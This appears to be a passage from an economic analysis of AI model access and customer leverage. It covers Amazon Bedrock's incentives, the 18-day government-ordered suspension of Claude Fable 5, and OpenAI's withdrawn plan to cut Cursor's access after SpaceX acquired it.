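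But Amazon's interests only partly match the insurers'. If an insurer moves from Claude to another model on Bedrock, Amazon keeps the customer. As an investor in Anthropic, Amazon also gains when Anthropic saves money by retiring old models. Amazon keeps Claude models available for longer than Anthropic does, but there is no public evidence that it has bargained over a safeguard for its customers.

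A sale through a cloud company is also worth less to Anthropic. Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the cloud companies about 16 cents in fees for every dollar of these sales in 2025. On the $2.2 million account, that fee would reduce the margin from $1 million to about $0.64 million. Anthropic would then need 47 such accounts, instead of 30, to justify the snapshot.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

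On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic began selling Fable 5, it received an export-control directive from the US government. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern (Willison, 2026). The most likely reason is that Amazon researchers had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards, since Anthropic added a classifier against that technique when it brought the model back. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the Department of Commerce had lifted the controls (Willison, 2026). It began to restore access the next day, after customers had been without the model for about 18 days.

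The suspension allows a test of what customers would do, but not of whether a developer gives way to them, because the government made the decision. Anthropic would have had to obey however much margin it expected to lose.

The model predicts that few customers would leave Anthropic. Every Claude model except Fable 5 and Mythos 5 still worked, and most businesses could not have finished testing Fable 5 in three days, so many could keep using the model they had used the week before. If doing without Fable 5 cost a company $10,000 a day, the 18-day interruption would cost it $180,000. With a switching cost of $1.5 million, the interruption would have to last more than 150 days for leaving to save money.

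The limited evidence on customers fits this prediction. Jan Karstens, the technology chief of the automation company Avantra, told ITPro that teams prepared for the sudden loss of any model "barely noticed", while everyone else "had to scramble". He gave no numbers, and his company's customers may not be typical. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the quarter that began on the day access returned, so any loss of customers was too small to reverse its growth.

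Karstens described a sudden loss of access, but he did not dispute the government's security concern or ask for the safeguards to stay as they were. No business customer is publicly known to have campaigned against the reason for the order. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal checks on the nationality of AI users. A firm that followed this advice would be preparing to comply with future orders rather than resist them.

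### OpenAI's plan to cut off Cursor

Cursor is a programming tool that lets users choose between models from several developers. SpaceX, which already owned xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date.

OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company cancelled its contract with Cursor mainly because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, which Musk's companies had broken before. Musk had admitted under oath that xAI distilled OpenAI's models, meaning that it used their outputs to train its own. OpenAI also mentioned safety, saying that as its models became more capable, it felt more accountable for how customers would use the forthcoming Astra. The contract allowed OpenAI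 to cancel only within a limited period after Cursor changed owner. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the most the contract provided for, but refused to supply any new models during that time.

OpenAI had an obvious commercial motive for making this safety argument, since a rival had just bought one of its customers. It still let individual programmers use its models inside Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI account or installing OpenAI's programming assistant, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026). So OpenAI objected to SpaceX acting as the intermediary, not to the programmers' work.

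The change would have disrupted some of those programmers more than others. Somebody who mainly asked questions in the chat window could connect an account, pay OpenAI separately and carry on. But that connection didn't cover Cursor's autocomplete, background agents or automations. A team that relied on those features would have had to choose and test another model for them.

Cursor itself had little to lose from OpenAI pulling its models. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) quoted Michael Truell, Cursor's co-founder, as saying that OpenAI's models served about 5% of its user traffic. Cursor also had other models ready. The Next Web (2026) argued that OpenAI had less leverage than it appeared to, because SpaceX now owned a leading AI developer. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*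 (2026) reported that Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, promised more computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

Truell objected to the loss of access and to what it meant for a business that builds on another company's model. He wrote that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform "to be neutral infrastructure for our business". In the published part of his response, he didn't call the notice too short or dispute the safety argument. Musk replied, "I couldn't care less", and then attacked the honesty of OpenAI's leaders, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

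OpenAI extended Cursor's access beyond 12 November, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, as reported in The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Cursor, by then renamed Grok Build, kept OpenAI's models and gained the GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI obtained stronger protections over how SpaceX could use its models and their outputs, and said it had also improved its own safeguards. Neither company disclosed the financial terms.

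The new protections may have made the contract less risky for OpenAI, so that keeping Cursor became worth more than dropping it. OpenAI may also have wanted to sell Astra to more programmers, or SpaceX may have paid more. No public evidence shows that complaints from Cursor's users changed OpenAI's mind. The known details of the deal suggest that OpenAI had more leverage than The Next Web expected. SpaceX owned a competing developer and needed OpenAI for only a twentieth of Cursor's traffic, yet it accepted tighter terms to keep the models.
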